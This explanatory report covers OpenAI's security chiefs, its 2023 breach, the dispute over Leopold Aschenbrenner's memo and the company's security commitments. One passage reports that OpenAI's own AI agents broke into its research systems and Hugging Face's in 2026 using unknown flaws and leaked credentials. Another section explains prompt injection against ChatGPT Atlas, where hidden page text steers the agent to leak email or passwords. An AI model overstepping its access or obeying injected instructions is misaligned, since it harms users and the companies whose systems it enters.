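# Who has led security at OpenAI, and what the company promised after its 2023 breach

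## The people who have run security at OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

Two people have held the title of chief information security officer (CISO) at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Matt Knight joined in 2020 and resigned in January 2026, and Dane Stuckey came from the data-analytics firm Palantir in October 2024. A CISO is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems, data and secrets. The job includes deciding which employees can access which systems, watching for intruders, leading the response to break-ins, and satisfying customers and auditors that the controls work.

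OpenAI has to protect customer data, as most companies do, but also technology that a rival or a foreign government might want more. About 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT in late 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), and they trusted it with files, passwords and payment details as well as conversations. On the technology side, the most obvious target is the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying for the training, which is enormously expensive. Research methods are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents and staff conversations. The intruder in the 2023 breach reached material of this sort in an online forum where staff discussed the company's technologies, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product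 secrets in 2023 data breach*.

Security here means protecting OpenAI's systems, data and technology against intruders and insiders. Safety, which other executives lead, means keeping the models themselves from doing harm. The press often confuses the two. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a safety post that deals with the dangers of very capable models. DigiBanglaTech's *OpenAI Opens Senior Role to Counter AI-Driven Cyber Risks* (2025) gave the title correctly, but Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI Hiring Chief Security Officer to Mitigate AI Risks* (2025) called the same $555,000 job "Chief Security Officer", which could easily have led readers to conclude that OpenAI was replacing Stuckey.

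### Matt Knight, from first hire to CISO

Knight began as an electrical engineer and says he got into security by accident. In a 2024 interview on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?*, he said he had needed a spectrum analyser, an expensive instrument for examining radio signals, and built his own from free software and cheap hardware. He then noticed that he could control many wireless devices by playing recorded signals back to them. That "really freaked me out", he said, and he began researching wireless security at night and on weekends. He later co-founded a small security research company, Agitator.

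Matthew Knight joined OpenAI in June 2020, as it was launching GPT-3, and Storyboard18 (2026) describes him as its first security hire. His title was head of security for four years. In that role he also ran IT and privacy, according to his Black Hat speaker biography, *Matthew Knight*.

Knight became CISO in September 2024, during the reshuffle that followed the resignation of the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* quotes a note by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time". Business Today (2024) reported that he would "officially become" CISO, which is about right, since he was already doing the work. Coinlive's version of the note also lists Knight among the executives who would report directly to Altman. That helps a security chief, who sometimes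 has to delay other executives' launches.

### Two security chiefs and a muddle over titles

About three weeks later, on 15 October 2024, Stuckey announced on X that he was joining OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that he had spent more than ten years in senior security roles at Palantir, including over six as its CISO. Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies* notes that his background is in digital forensics and incident response. People in that field work out what an intruder did and get them out.

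Some people read the hire politically, because Palantir is a military contractor and OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses that January. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, mentioned the two facts together but allowed that the appointment might be just a new hire. The appointment came four months after Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board.

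What the hire did to Knight's title is less clear. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) and heise's *From Palantir to OpenAI* gave incompatible answers, and other outlets divided the same way:

| Outlet | Stuckey | Knight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg Law | Co-CISO | Co-CISO |
| SecurityWeek | CISO | Head of security |
| heise | CISO | Remains head of security |
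| Digital Watch | CISO | Head of security |

The majority version probably comes from Stuckey's announcement, in which he said he would work alongside Knight, whom he called head of security. That doesn't show that Knight had stopped being CISO. If he had, he would have given up the title within three weeks of getting it, and later descriptions give him both titles. The evidence better fits the Bloomberg account, in which OpenAI had two CISOs for a while and Knight also kept using his older title.

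Sources also conflict on how long the arrangement lasted. When Knight resigned on 26 January 2026, Storyboard18 called him vice president and CISO, but he had left the CISO post months before. In a podcast of 10 December 2025, preserved in a machine transcript as StationLM's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code* (2025), Knight introduced himself as vice president of security products and research and said he had previously been "OpenAI's CISO and head of security" for five years. His own account of his title should carry more weight than a news item's, particularly since a conference page, Fordham University's *Fireside Chat* (2025), also says he "now serves as VP of security products".

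The date of the change is less certain. Five years from June 2020 would be mid-2025. Techstrong TV's *Tracking Progress in AI for Cybersecurity* (2025) still listed Knight as CISO on 8 July, but that page presents a conference talk he may have given earlier. Most likely, Knight ran security on his own until October 2024 and shared the CISO title with Stuckey until around mid-2025, when he left and Stuckey became sole CISO.

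Fortune (2025) called Stuckey CISO in October 2025, he signed a company statement with that title on 12 November, and a later report in Fortune (2025) used it again on 23 December. The December report is the last dated confirmation, and it predates both Knight's resignation and the changes of 2026. Stuckey may well still be CISO in December 2026, but the report is too old to confirm it.

In his farewell, Knight wrote that it felt like the right time to leave, now that his last project had launched. Altman thanked him for building a world-class security team.

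### Knight on language models as a defender's tool

In public, Knight has talked mostly about getting language models to do security work. He arrived in 2020 with plans to automate much of the job using GPT-3, but he said on the podcast that he managed to automate "nothing". When his team gave the model log lines to classify or code with a bug to spot, it failed at the task or gave a made-up answer.

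GPT-4 changed his mind. In the summer of 2022, when the model was about half trained, his team gave it logs of commands typed on servers and asked it to decide, as a security analyst would, whether a human should review them. It cleared an engineer's routine set-up of a web server and added a few tips for making the server safer. The team then made the logs more suspicious, up to someone opening a "reverse shell", a connection that hands control of a machine to an outsider, and the model called for a human review. A second test used more than 60,000 leaked chat messages, written in Russian slang, from a defunct criminal gang. GPT-4 could explain whom the gang was attacking and how it got in. It also picked up that many of the victims were noticing the gang and throwing it out.

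These are good anecdotes, but Knight gave no false-alarm rate, which is most of what a security team would want to know about a tool that reads logs all day.

The uses he described at the RSA security conference in May 2024 were more modest. Pluralsight's *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity* (2024) lists four:

- sending employees' questions to the right security engineer
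- drafting incident reports from engineers' chats
- asking an employee whether a risky setting was deliberate, before an engineer picks up the case
- weeding out irrelevant submissions to the bug bounty, which pays outside researchers who report security flaws

In each case a person still handled the result. Knight also said that the models sometimes made up entries when asked for a list of known vulnerabilities, and that they performed poorly on raw recordings of network traffic.

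His general argument, which he set out for OpenSSF a month later, is that security teams never have enough expertise, speed or reach, and that AI helps most where they are short. In the same interview he promoted OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, which offered outside researchers $1 million in cash plus credits for using OpenAI's models. He suggested projects to rewrite old code in "memory-safe" programming languages, which rule out a common family of bugs. He also suggested work on confidential computing for GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so that data stays protected even while a chip is processing it. This is directly relevant to OpenAI's own security, because the company has to load its model weights onto chips to use them.

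By 2025 Knight was working on Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. He led the project after leaving the CISO post. Aardvark reads a body of code and builds a threat model, an assessment of what the code needs to protect and how it might fail. It then looks for vulnerabilities and tries to trigger each one in a sealed test environment to confirm it is real. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, writes a fix, which Aardvark scans. Ideally, a human sees the flaw and the fix together. Knight said Aardvark had found a memory-corruption bug in OpenSSH, a program that administrators widely use to log in to servers and that experts have examined for decades. OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security in March 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*.

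Knight thinks all this favours defenders. His host raised the standard objection that an attacker can fail 99 times and needs to succeed once, while a defender has to be right every time. Knight called that debatable, since an intruder who gets in may soon be thrown out and defenders can run the models as often as attackers can. He also argued that volunteers who maintain widely used free software, with no security staff of their own, stand to gain the most.

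In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into its research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They combined previously unknown vulnerabilities with leaked credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Aardvark is also designed to find unknown vulnerabilities, so the incident shows how similar defensive and offensive tools are. That complicates Knight's optimism, though it doesn't refute the claim, which was about who benefits more overall. The incident also makes safety and security harder to separate, because the intruder was the company's own model.

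### Stuckey on prompt injection and user privacy

Stuckey's best-known public statement as CISO is a long post on X from October 2025, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and shop for the user. The post was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. An attack might only nudge the agent towards one product while shopping, or it might make the agent send the attacker private email or passwords.

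Stuckey wrote that the goal was for people to trust the agent as they would their most "security-aware colleague or friend". He listed OpenAI's defences, including systems to detect and block attacks and training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions. Users could choose a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without access to their accounts. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" was supposed to pause the agent if the user looked away. He conceded that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem".

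The software developer Simon Willison (2025) went through the post almost line by line in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. He welcomed its candour and liked logged out mode. He was much less convinced by the guardrails, because a determined attacker will keep trying until one attempt gets through, and in this field "99% is a failing grade". Watch mode didn't work as promised in his own quick test on GitHub and a banking site. It didn't trigger on either, and Atlas carried on after he had switched to another application.

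Two months later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune reported. That is in tension with Stuckey's goal, though not strictly contradictory, since people trust colleagues who occasionally fall for scams. But colleagues don't read thousands of strangers' web pages with access to your passwords.

His other major statement, in November 2025, was partly a legal argument. The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence. Stuckey wrote that the demand broke with "common-sense security practices" and would expose people who had nothing to do with the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reported that he wrote this after a court order against the company. It also quoted the law professor Matthew Sag, who warned against over-dramatizing and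 said the data was for analysis and nobody was proposing to publish it. A Times spokesperson said that "No ChatGPT user’s privacy is at risk", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

OpenAI's question-and-answer section, below Stuckey's signature, is somewhat less alarming. It says the company was removing names and passwords from the chats, and that the Times would be legally required to keep the chats private. Stuckey's concern was still reasonable, because giving lawyers and consultants a large amount of sensitive data creates more places from which someone could steal it, whatever the court orders require.

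More important for OpenAI's security programme, Stuckey said the company was working on client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which would scramble them on the user's device so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. Automated systems would look for dangerous use, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. The encryption would make this screening difficult, because OpenAI couldn't read the messages. Stuckey promised to give details later.

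### Who does what in 2026

Since Knight left, job titles have become a poor guide to who protects OpenAI's systems. The biggest change came from outside the security department. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, has taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. It cites two anonymous people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

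If the figure is right, the commitment is large and helps explain the choice of Sottiaux. A CISO can write rules about who may see what, but engineers have to rebuild the systems to enforce them, and product executives usually control far more engineers than security chiefs do. A less flattering explanation is that the existing arrangements weren't getting the work done, as staff who had raised warnings for years would say. The reassignment also came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have been another motive, though that is an inference from the timing.

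Michael Aiello works on securing software outside OpenAI. He joined around June 2026 with Clint Gibler, who announced the move in his security newsletter, tl;dr sec, under the title *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*. Gibler said he had joined to lead OpenAI's "Cyber efforts" but gave no title for Aiello. Aiello is a former CISO of Goldman Sachs and had also led product for Google's cloud security business. Gibler described the work as securing the world's software, especially open-source code and critical infrastructure. The pair are therefore closer to succeeding Knight in his last job, on security products, than in his earlier role as CISO.

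Dan Driscoll's job has even less to do with protecting OpenAI itself. On 2 November 2026 the company named Driscoll, the former US Secretary of the Army, its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a new post. He is to advise on how governments, particularly US allies, can use AI to strengthen national and cyber security, and to help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need.

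## The 2023 breach and the dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI kept the 2023 breach out of the news for about fifteen months. The New York Times revealed it on 4 July 2024. Almost everything the public knows about the breach comes from that article, which relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints the article in full.

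According to the two sources, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

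OpenAI has since confirmed part of this. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reported that a spokesperson told TechRepublic the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees the year before. Accounts of the breach itself and the internal briefings therefore no longer depend on anonymous sources, though claims about the extent of the theft and the hacker's identity still do. People at the all-hands meeting could reliably report what executives said, but if the executives had underestimated the damage, their listeners would have too. The Times article doesn't explain how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or which discussions the hacker read.

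Later coverage adds little independent support. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*, for example, carries a Reuters summary of the Times article. OpenAI did not immediately comment to Reuters.

### OpenAI's reasons for staying silent

The executives did not make the breach public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. This reasoning is normal for a company, since American breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data, and a company that loses only its own secrets often has nobody it must notify. A bug that exposed users' payment information that same spring was much more visible, because OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 to fix it, according to Digital Trends.

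But stolen designs can matter a great deal to rivals and foreign governments, even when customers lose nothing. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* connects this to US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Those controls achieve less if China can steal what it needs from a poorly defended company.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. A lab two years behind on methods would then need about ten times as much computing power to keep up. He thought US chip controls might triple Chinese labs' computing costs, so by his figures, stealing one year's worth of methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

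He also thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the breach, wouldn't help China much without the "underlying recipe". If he's right, the fact that the hacker never reached the models is less reassuring than it sounds, because a forum where researchers discuss their work could plausibly contain parts of the recipe. But these are his rough estimates, and a few forum threads might contain far less than a year's progress.

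Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was less worried. She told the Times that the theft of Anthropic's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road". Her comment was about misuse of the technology, but a stolen method could also help a competitor catch up without harming the public.

The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the breach a threat to national security. This explanation is weaker, because OpenAI could only say that it hadn't found any ties, and the FBI would have been better placed than a young technology company to look for them. A private individual can also sell what they steal, or pass it to a government later. Private and state interests aren't always easy to separate,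 either. The OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal, who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne.

Some employees drew the opposite conclusion from the hacker's supposed independence, reasoning that if one person acting alone could break in, a foreign intelligence service surely could too.

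OpenAI's reasons justify keeping the news from the public better than they justify keeping it from the FBI. A public announcement might have encouraged other attackers to try the same systems. But OpenAI could have told the FBI privately, and breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it. OpenAI did at least brief its whole staff, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the incident entirely.

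Matt Knight, who ran security at the time of the breach, gave the Times an interview for the article. The paper printed two of his remarks, neither of them about the decision to stay silent. One concerned foreign employees, whom some people saw as a possible route for espionage. US federal and California law bar OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality, and Knight said the company needed "the best and brightest minds", adding, "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out." In the other, he said OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT" and was still working to understand the risks and become more resilient. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of whether the defences were good enough in early 2023.

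### The memo, the HR warning and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote an internal memo about the company's security. In June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him, he gave his account of events in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

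He said the memo had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he said, management was clearly very unhappy, apparently because the board had started pressing it about security. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He also said an HR employee told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

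Aschenbrenner admitted that he hadn't always been diplomatic. Later in the interview with Patel, he complained more broadly that leaders kept telling him security was the "number one priority" but wouldn't spend serious money on it or accept trade-offs for it.

*Lock Down the Labs* is probably the best public guide to what he was arguing for. In it, he accuses the leading AI companies in general of "random startup security". He wrote that thousands of people could see the most important secrets with almost no background checks, and that companies kept sensitive material on online services that were easy to hack. He thought that only a few dozen people needed the details of any breakthrough, and that companies could vet and monitor those people closely. As evidence that this could work, he cited quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

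One objection to such measures is that they slow research down. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10% slowdown might hurt a single company competitively, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted the slowdown than if China stole everything.

The essay also makes the memo's central claim look less specific to OpenAI. Aschenbrenner thought no private company could reliably keep out a determined Chinese effort without government help. He wrote that even Google DeepMind, which he guessed had the best security of any lab, admitted to having only the most basic protections for its weights. By that standard, security was almost certainly insufficient at OpenAI and every other lab. His public account doesn't show whether OpenAI's was worse than its competitors'.

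OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing a single anonymous source, and said it wasn't clear what he had leaked. OpenAI also fired another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over the same kind of allegation. Morris (2024) later wrote in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked information to journalists, which doesn't match his own account.

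Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do anything a human brain can. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at OpenAI then. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides didn't work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the superalignment team had already announced a four-year planning horizon.

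Aschenbrenner said the memo contributed to his firing because OpenAI told him that his earlier warning was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". In his account, the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him, and the memo made the punishment harsher. This is a narrower claim than some headlines suggested, such as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, though that article does explain both the memo and the document.

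OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his descriptions of its security. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that OpenAI also denied that the concerns he took to the board led to his departure.

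These accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI distinguishes between the concerns themselves and the warning he got for how he raised them. Bourgeois's statement doesn't address the warning or the alleged remark about racism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8* (2024), thought the story looked like retaliation against a whistleblower if it was true and complete, and noted that OpenAI had gone more than a week without denying it. He also said readers had heard only one side. I would give the silence little weight, since companies seldom discuss why they fired someone.

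Some circumstances favour OpenAI. It dismissed Izmailov at the same time, which suggests a wider hunt for leaks, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the sackings followed an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had promoted him only a few months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a long-running grudge over the memo. Other details favour him. He said a company lawyer had asked about his views on security, whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023. The board had briefly removed Sam Altman that month, and Aschenbrenner had declined to sign the staff letter demanding that the directors resign. If those questions reflect the real motive, office politics may have mattered more than the memo.

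Aschenbrenner is a good witness to what he wrote and what people told him, but he can only infer why they acted. He also has his own interests, having launched an AI-themed hedge fund around the time he published the essays. Goldman reports that the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. But Aschenbrenner says he turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign OpenAI's exit papers, so speaking freely cost him money. His discretion is also in dispute. Two people told Goldman they had overheard him tell the head of another AI company how many GPUs OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the company head both denied it through spokespeople, and Goldman says the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

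A spokesperson's statement is most useful as evidence when it contains a concession, as OpenAI's did about the breach. It establishes little more than the company's official position on why Aschenbrenner was dismissed. The HR warning and any written record of the dismissal meeting would be much better evidence than either side's public account.

### Whether the 2023 breach prompted the memo

Many readers of the Times article would have assumed that the breach prompted Aschenbrenner's memo. Morris wrote that it "led" him to send it. The order of events makes this doubtful:

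- **Early 2023:** A hacker takes details from the employee forum, according to the Times's two sources.
- **April 2023:** Executives tell staff and the board.
- **2023, after the board briefing:** Aschenbrenner joins, according to OpenAI.
- **Later in 2023:** He circulates the memo internally. By his account, the "major security incident" follows a few weeks later, then he sends the memo to board members and receives the HR warning.
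- **Around autumn 2023:** He writes the brainstorming document, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July. He doesn't say whether this was before or after the memo.
- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses him. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, covered the news on 12 April.
- **June 2024:** He gives the Patel interview and publishes *Situational Awareness*.
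- **4 July 2024:** The Times reveals the breach.

The dispute depends on when Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board "before he joined the company". The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shortened copy of the article, leaves that sentence out, so its readers could not have noticed the timing problem. Aschenbrenner's own account gives a rough date. He said OpenAI fired him just before his equity "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest. At most startups that comes after a year, which would mean he joined in spring 2023, around the time of the all-hands meeting or soon after.

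Aschenbrenner also said he wrote the memo before the incident, while he was working at OpenAI. If his order of events and OpenAI's dates are both correct, the incident can't have been the 2023 breach.

The Times did connect the two, reporting that he had "alluded to the breach" on a podcast. Bourgeois seemed to accept the connection when she included "this incident" among the things he had mischaracterised, though she may only have been answering the newspaper's question. Aschenbrenner might also have misremembered the order of events, or meant when he heard about the breach. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at that point "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote doesn't identify the item, so it remains unclear whether he meant the breach.

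This evidence isn't enough to show that the breach prompted the memo, and the dates make it less likely. If a different incident prompted it, OpenAI had a second serious security problem in 2023 that its statements to the Times and TechRepublic don't mention. The board members who received the memo could probably settle this, since they would know whether executives had already briefed them on the incident that worried Aschenbrenner.

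## What OpenAI has promised, and who on the board oversees it

OpenAI made its first formal promise about model weights in July 2023, a few months after the breach. It published several more commitments and set up a board committee before The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. Some of these steps may have been a response to the breach, but the company didn't say so.

### Promises from before the breach became public

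On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, where someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information, to protect their unreleased model weights. Each company would limit access to those weights to people whose jobs required it and run a programme to detect insider threats. The companies also agreed to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bug bounties.

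Outsiders can't really check the part of the pledge about model weights, because almost any spending counts as investment and only the company knows who has access. OpenAI has reported on its own progress, first in October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit, in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, which is listed in the AGORA policy database. The update for the Paris summit in February 2025 proves very little. OpenAI (2025) restated the pledge in the past tense, writing that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards".

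The pledge also covered the wrong thing, judging by the 2023 breach. The hacker never reached the models, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge and still lost the same material.

The next commitment was also mainly about weights. Weights are just files, as The Decoder pointed out, but a model has to be online to be useful, so a company can't simply lock them in a disconnected vault. In OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published on 3 May, the company proposed six measures:

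- Trusted computing for AI chips. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip that runs them, and each chip would prove cryptographically that it was genuine. Someone who broke into the storage system would get only scrambled files.
- Isolation of networks and tenants. AI systems would be able to run cut off from the internet. A cloud provider's other customers, and its own engineers, would have no route to the weights.
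- Better operational and physical security at data centres. Besides strict entry controls and constant monitoring, OpenAI suggested remote "kill switches" that could isolate a site or wipe its data after a suspected break-in.
- Audit and compliance programmes written for AI, to supplement the general security standards that companies already follow.
- AI for cyber defence. Security teams would use models to speed up their work, as Matt Knight was already arguing.
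- Resilience, redundancy and research. Because every control can fail, defences would overlap, and researchers would keep looking for ways around them.

These are mostly proposals to the industry, without deadlines. OpenAI can't deliver all of them alone, since encrypting weights all the way to the chip, for instance, depends on the chipmakers. The AI-specific audits would help outsiders most, because they would let someone other than OpenAI judge its security against an agreed standard.

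OpenAI (2024) published a list of its safety practices on 21 May for the AI Seoul Summit, and this one did cover the kind of material the hacker took. The company wrote that it gave access to training environments and its most valuable algorithmic secrets only to people who needed to know. This was a claim about current practice, and outsiders could not test it. Four months later OpenAI was working on "expanded" internal segmentation, so the existing restrictions could evidently be improved.

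The most detailed account from this period is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on 5 June 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the main controls. More than one person must approve access to unreleased model weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic make stolen files harder to send out. A system called AccessManager gives researchers only the access they need, for a limited time.

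OpenAI kept its detection methods secret, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check them. It also said that an outside consultancy had tested its research environment by trying to break in, but it didn't publish the results. The post appeared a day after Leopold Aschenbrenner's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, but it probably wasn't a reply, since a technical post like this takes longer than a day to write and approve.

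### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. The two leaders of the superalignment team had resigned that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, had complained publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. The committee therefore looks more like a response to that dispute than to the 2023 breach.

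At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it wasn't independent of management. Sam Altman was a member, and so was Knight, who would have been reviewing his own department's work.

Its first task was a 90-day review. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI published the recommendations in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and said it was adopting them. On security, it was "pursuing" more segmentation of internal information, so that employees can see only the projects they work on. This recommendation is the most relevant to the 2023 breach, because an intruder who took over one employee's account would see much less. The company also planned to hire more people for its round-the-clock security operations teams, but didn't say how many or by when.

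The third item was an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group through which AI companies would warn each other about attacks. OpenAI said only that it was "carefully evaluating" the idea, which didn't commit it to creating one. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to lead the creation of such a centre, which suggests that the industry hadn't built one.

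The September update also changed the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Altman left, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*).

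The committee's powers grew again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and needed Delaware's attorney general not to object. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require OpenAI to make fixes or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

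Some of these terms are easy to check because OpenAI publishes its list of directors. One required the OpenAI Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board. In September 2026, weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Most of the directors who sat on both boards still do, including Altman.

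How the committee uses its powers is much harder to see. Kolter hadn't commented publicly on that year's security incidents when Christiano joined, according to Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA. Halting a launch is a poor way to fix weak internal security, because a thief may be after an unreleased model, which a delay doesn't protect. The power to demand other fixes matters more here, but outsiders would learn of such a demand only if OpenAI announced it.

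### Paul Nakasone's role

OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June that Nakasone was joining its board and the committee. Until earlier that year, he had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber-defence force. As a director, he oversees the executives who run security at OpenAI but doesn't run it himself.

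OpenAI said it needed the former NSA chief's help to protect its supercomputers, model weights and customer data from increasingly capable attackers, and to understand how AI could strengthen cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) described the appointment as part of an effort to convince sceptics that OpenAI was taking safety seriously. Both explanations can be true. Few people know more than he does about how governments break into computer systems, and a board without that knowledge would struggle to judge whether the answers it got about security were sound or only reassuring.

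Critics distrusted him because of the same career. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, called the appointment a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". Nakasone took over the agency only in 2018, so he wasn't responsible for what Snowden had exposed. But under him the NSA bought records of Americans' internet use from data brokers without warrants, as it acknowledged in letters that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024. Nakasone also argued for renewing Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

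Snowden gave no evidence that Nakasone would pass on users' conversations, and board members don't normally have access to them. The worry is still understandable, given how much people tell ChatGPT. The client-side encryption that Dane Stuckey promised in 2025 would address it better than any argument about Nakasone's character, because OpenAI would have no readable messages to hand over.

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Nakasone as a director, and Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* listed him on both the board and the committee on 23 June 2026. The Foundation mentioned no departures when it announced Christiano's appointment in September, so Nakasone probably still holds both seats.

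### The 2025 framework and tighter internal access

In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for models capable of causing severe harm. The framework is mainly about safety, but security is relevant because a thief could run a stolen model without OpenAI's safeguards.

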